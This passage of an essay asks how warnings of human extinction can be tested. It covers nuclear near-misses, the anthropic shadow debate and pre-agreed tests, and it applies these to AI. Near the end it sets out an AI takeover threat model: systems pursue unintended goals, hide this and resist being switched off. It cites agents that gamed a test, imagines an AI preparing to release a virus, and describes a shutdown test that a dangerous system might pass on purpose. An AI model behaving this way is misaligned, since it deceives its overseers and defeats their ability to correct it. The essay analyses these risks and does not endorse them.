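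Luck becomes a less convincing explanation as the list of narrow escapes grows. *Nuclear war anthropics*, a forum post, quotes the podcast host Julia Galef, who would have given many of these incidents about a 25% chance of ending in nuclear war. With ten such incidents, the chance of escaping every time would be about 6%. Galef took this as a reason to doubt the individual estimates. Perhaps officers like Arkhipov were more likely to hold back than they seem in retrospect.

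Mueller concludes that either "we are the luckiest people in history" or people have overstated the risks. But escaping a serious risk doesn't require extraordinary luck. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the engineer Martin Hellman estimates the risk of a major nuclear war at very roughly 1% a year. At that rate, the chance of going 71 years without one, counting from 1955, when both superpowers had thousands of warheads, is about 49%. Yet a child born today who lives to 85 would have a 57% chance of seeing one. The absence of such a war so far is strong evidence against Morgenthau's claim, but it doesn't rule out Hellman's estimate.

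Mueller also concedes part of the warners' case, granting in the 2018 essay that awareness of the danger led to better safety practices. In the 2026 essay, Mueller approves of the argument in a *New York Times* editorial that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." If restraint partly explains the quiet, the danger was real enough to need restraining, and those who warned about it may deserve some credit.

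Unlike extinction, an all-out nuclear war would have left survivors, who would have known that Morgenthau was right. *We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy*, an essay generally sympathetic to warnings like his, cites estimates that such a war would kill around 70% of the world's population.

### The anthropic shadow

If a disaster would leave no survivors, people may have a further reason to distrust their own quiet history. They can only ever look back on a past in which their ancestors survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes people underestimate the risk of disasters that could have wiped them out. ("Anthropic" here means "relating to human observers" and has nothing to do with the company.)

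In their example, a giant volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and humans have only a 10% chance of surviving it. Among 1,000 planets in this position, about 500 would have no eruption, and people would survive on all of those. People would survive on about 50 of the other 500. So about 550 planets would still have people, and only 50 of these, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past. The real risk was 50%, 5.5 times the rate that survivors would find in their records. If nobody could survive an eruption, survivors would never find one in their past, however common eruptions were.

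In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. Ćirković and colleagues started from a known risk and calculated what survivors would find. Real people instead know what they have found and want to know the risk. They also know that they have survived, which would be unlikely if the risk were high.

A larger example shows how much this matters. Take 100,000 dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption is 50% every million years, and 100,000 safer ones, where it is one in 11. As before, people have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. After 11 million years:

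| | Planets that still have people | Those with exactly one eruption on record |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous planets | 139 | 54 |
| Safer planets | about 39,100 | about 3,860 |

Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors on a dangerous planet usually have a reassuring record, most often a single eruption in 11 million years. But hardly anyone survives on such planets, so a person with that record is about 70 times as likely to live on a safer planet as on a dangerous one.

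Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth. Her existence never depended on the Earth's volcanoes, so she can clearly treat the long survival of life here as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. People on Earth know the same facts about the planet as she does, and Thomas sees no reason for them to conclude anything different.

The essay *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* reaches a similar result for a simplified Cold War. It compares a world where such a conflict has a 99% chance of causing extinction with one where the chance is 10%. Surviving the conflict favours the safer world by 90 to one. The two best-known theories of how to reason from one's own existence both give this answer, though they often disagree.

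The dispute matters for some extinction warnings. When physicists planned powerful particle colliders, some people feared that a collision might destroy the Earth. Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied in 1983 that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years, and the Earth and the Moon were still here. Ćirković and colleagues say this is no reassurance, since nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. By Thomas's reasoning, the Earth's survival is good evidence that such collisions are safe.

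*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, offers a way round this problem, based on the Earth's fairly late formation in the history of the universe. If natural events often destroyed whole regions of space, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed earlier, before the destruction. From the Earth's late formation, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that such events happen in our galaxy less than once in a billion years. So even people who accept the anthropic shadow can be reassured about cosmic rays.

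Thomas's argument seems stronger, though it relies on a contested view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. If Thomas is right, a warner can't dismiss humanity's survival as something people were bound to observe, and survival counts against the warning by the ordinary amount. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, survival counts for less, but that would not make extinction any more likely.

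Neither view helps much with AI. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, which is good evidence that natural disasters rarely wipe out a species like ours, but capable AI has existed for only a few of those years.

### Predicting the steps before the last one

Someone who warns of extinction can't wait for it to happen, but can predict the steps that would lead to it. Hellman illustrates this with Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000. Then a tyre hit debris and burst, pieces of the tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. Before the crash, Concorde's tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of Concorde's failures had punctured a fuel tank. An analyst who had listed these four steps in advance would have seen the first two happen repeatedly and might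 have grounded the plane.

Suppose a warning about AI also has four steps: AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended, hide this from their developers, become able to defeat any attempt to stop them, and then kill everyone. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 6%. If investigators confirm the first two, it rises to 25%. The agents that gamed their test at OpenAI in July 2026 are some evidence for the first step.

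Such a prediction helps the warner's case only if sceptics expected something else. A sceptic who agrees that AI will cheat on tests, but thinks people will always be able to switch it off, is not proved wrong when it cheats. The warner should therefore choose predictions that the sceptic rejects, write them down beforehand and count the ones that fail.

Successful predictions of this kind can vindicate the premises of an extinction warning, but not the warning itself. Concorde's analysts could have estimated the last two steps from fires and crashes on other aircraft, but nobody has a comparable record of other civilisations that built advanced AI.

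### Arguing from a known mechanism

A well-tested mechanism can sometimes support a warning of human extinction without anyone having observed such an event. Astronomers can tell that an asteroid is on a collision course without seeing one destroy humanity, because they have tested the laws of motion on thousands of other objects. Similarly, Ćirković and colleagues argue that people can estimate the risk of a collision with a star or black hole from what they see in the sky. This estimate largely escapes the anthropic shadow because it doesn't depend on the Earth's history.

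Knowing the mechanism can therefore vindicate the claim of extinction itself, if every step from cause to outcome is well understood. An asteroid impact too large for anyone to survive comes close to meeting this standard. AI is far from meeting it, because researchers can study how today's systems behave but have no tested law that predicts what a much more capable system would do.

The best evidence would probably come from a narrow escape. Suppose developers caught an AI system preparing to release an engineered virus, and outside investigators confirmed that the virus was deadly and that the system could have released it. That would vindicate a warning of catastrophe, such as billions of deaths. Vindicating a warning of extinction would be much harder, because the investigators would also have to show that the virus would have killed people on remote islands and in sealed shelters, and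 that no vaccine would have arrived in time.

### Saying what would change one's mind

A warner can also agree in advance on a result that would count against the warning. Suppose outside researchers plan to give the most capable AI systems strong reasons and real opportunities to resist being switched off. The warner and a sceptic agree that the systems would have a 90% chance of not resisting if the sceptic is right, and a 50% chance if the warner is right, because a dangerous system might behave well on purpose.

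An undecided observer's belief in the warning should fall from 50% to about 36% if the systems pass, and rise to about 83% if they fail. Either result would be much stronger evidence about a 10% risk than ten years of survival. An agreement like this answers much of Mueller's complaint, because it gives a modest warning a real chance of losing credibility.

A failed test still can't vindicate the claim of extinction, because it would show directly only that some systems resist being switched off, which is one of the premises. The 83% also depends on the figures the two sides agree on, and they may find it harder to agree on those than on the test.

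Sceptics can make the same kind of commitment. In a 2026 essay, Mueller criticises the warners for making a claim that survival can't refute, but the essay doesn't name any discovery about AI that would make Mueller take the danger more seriously.
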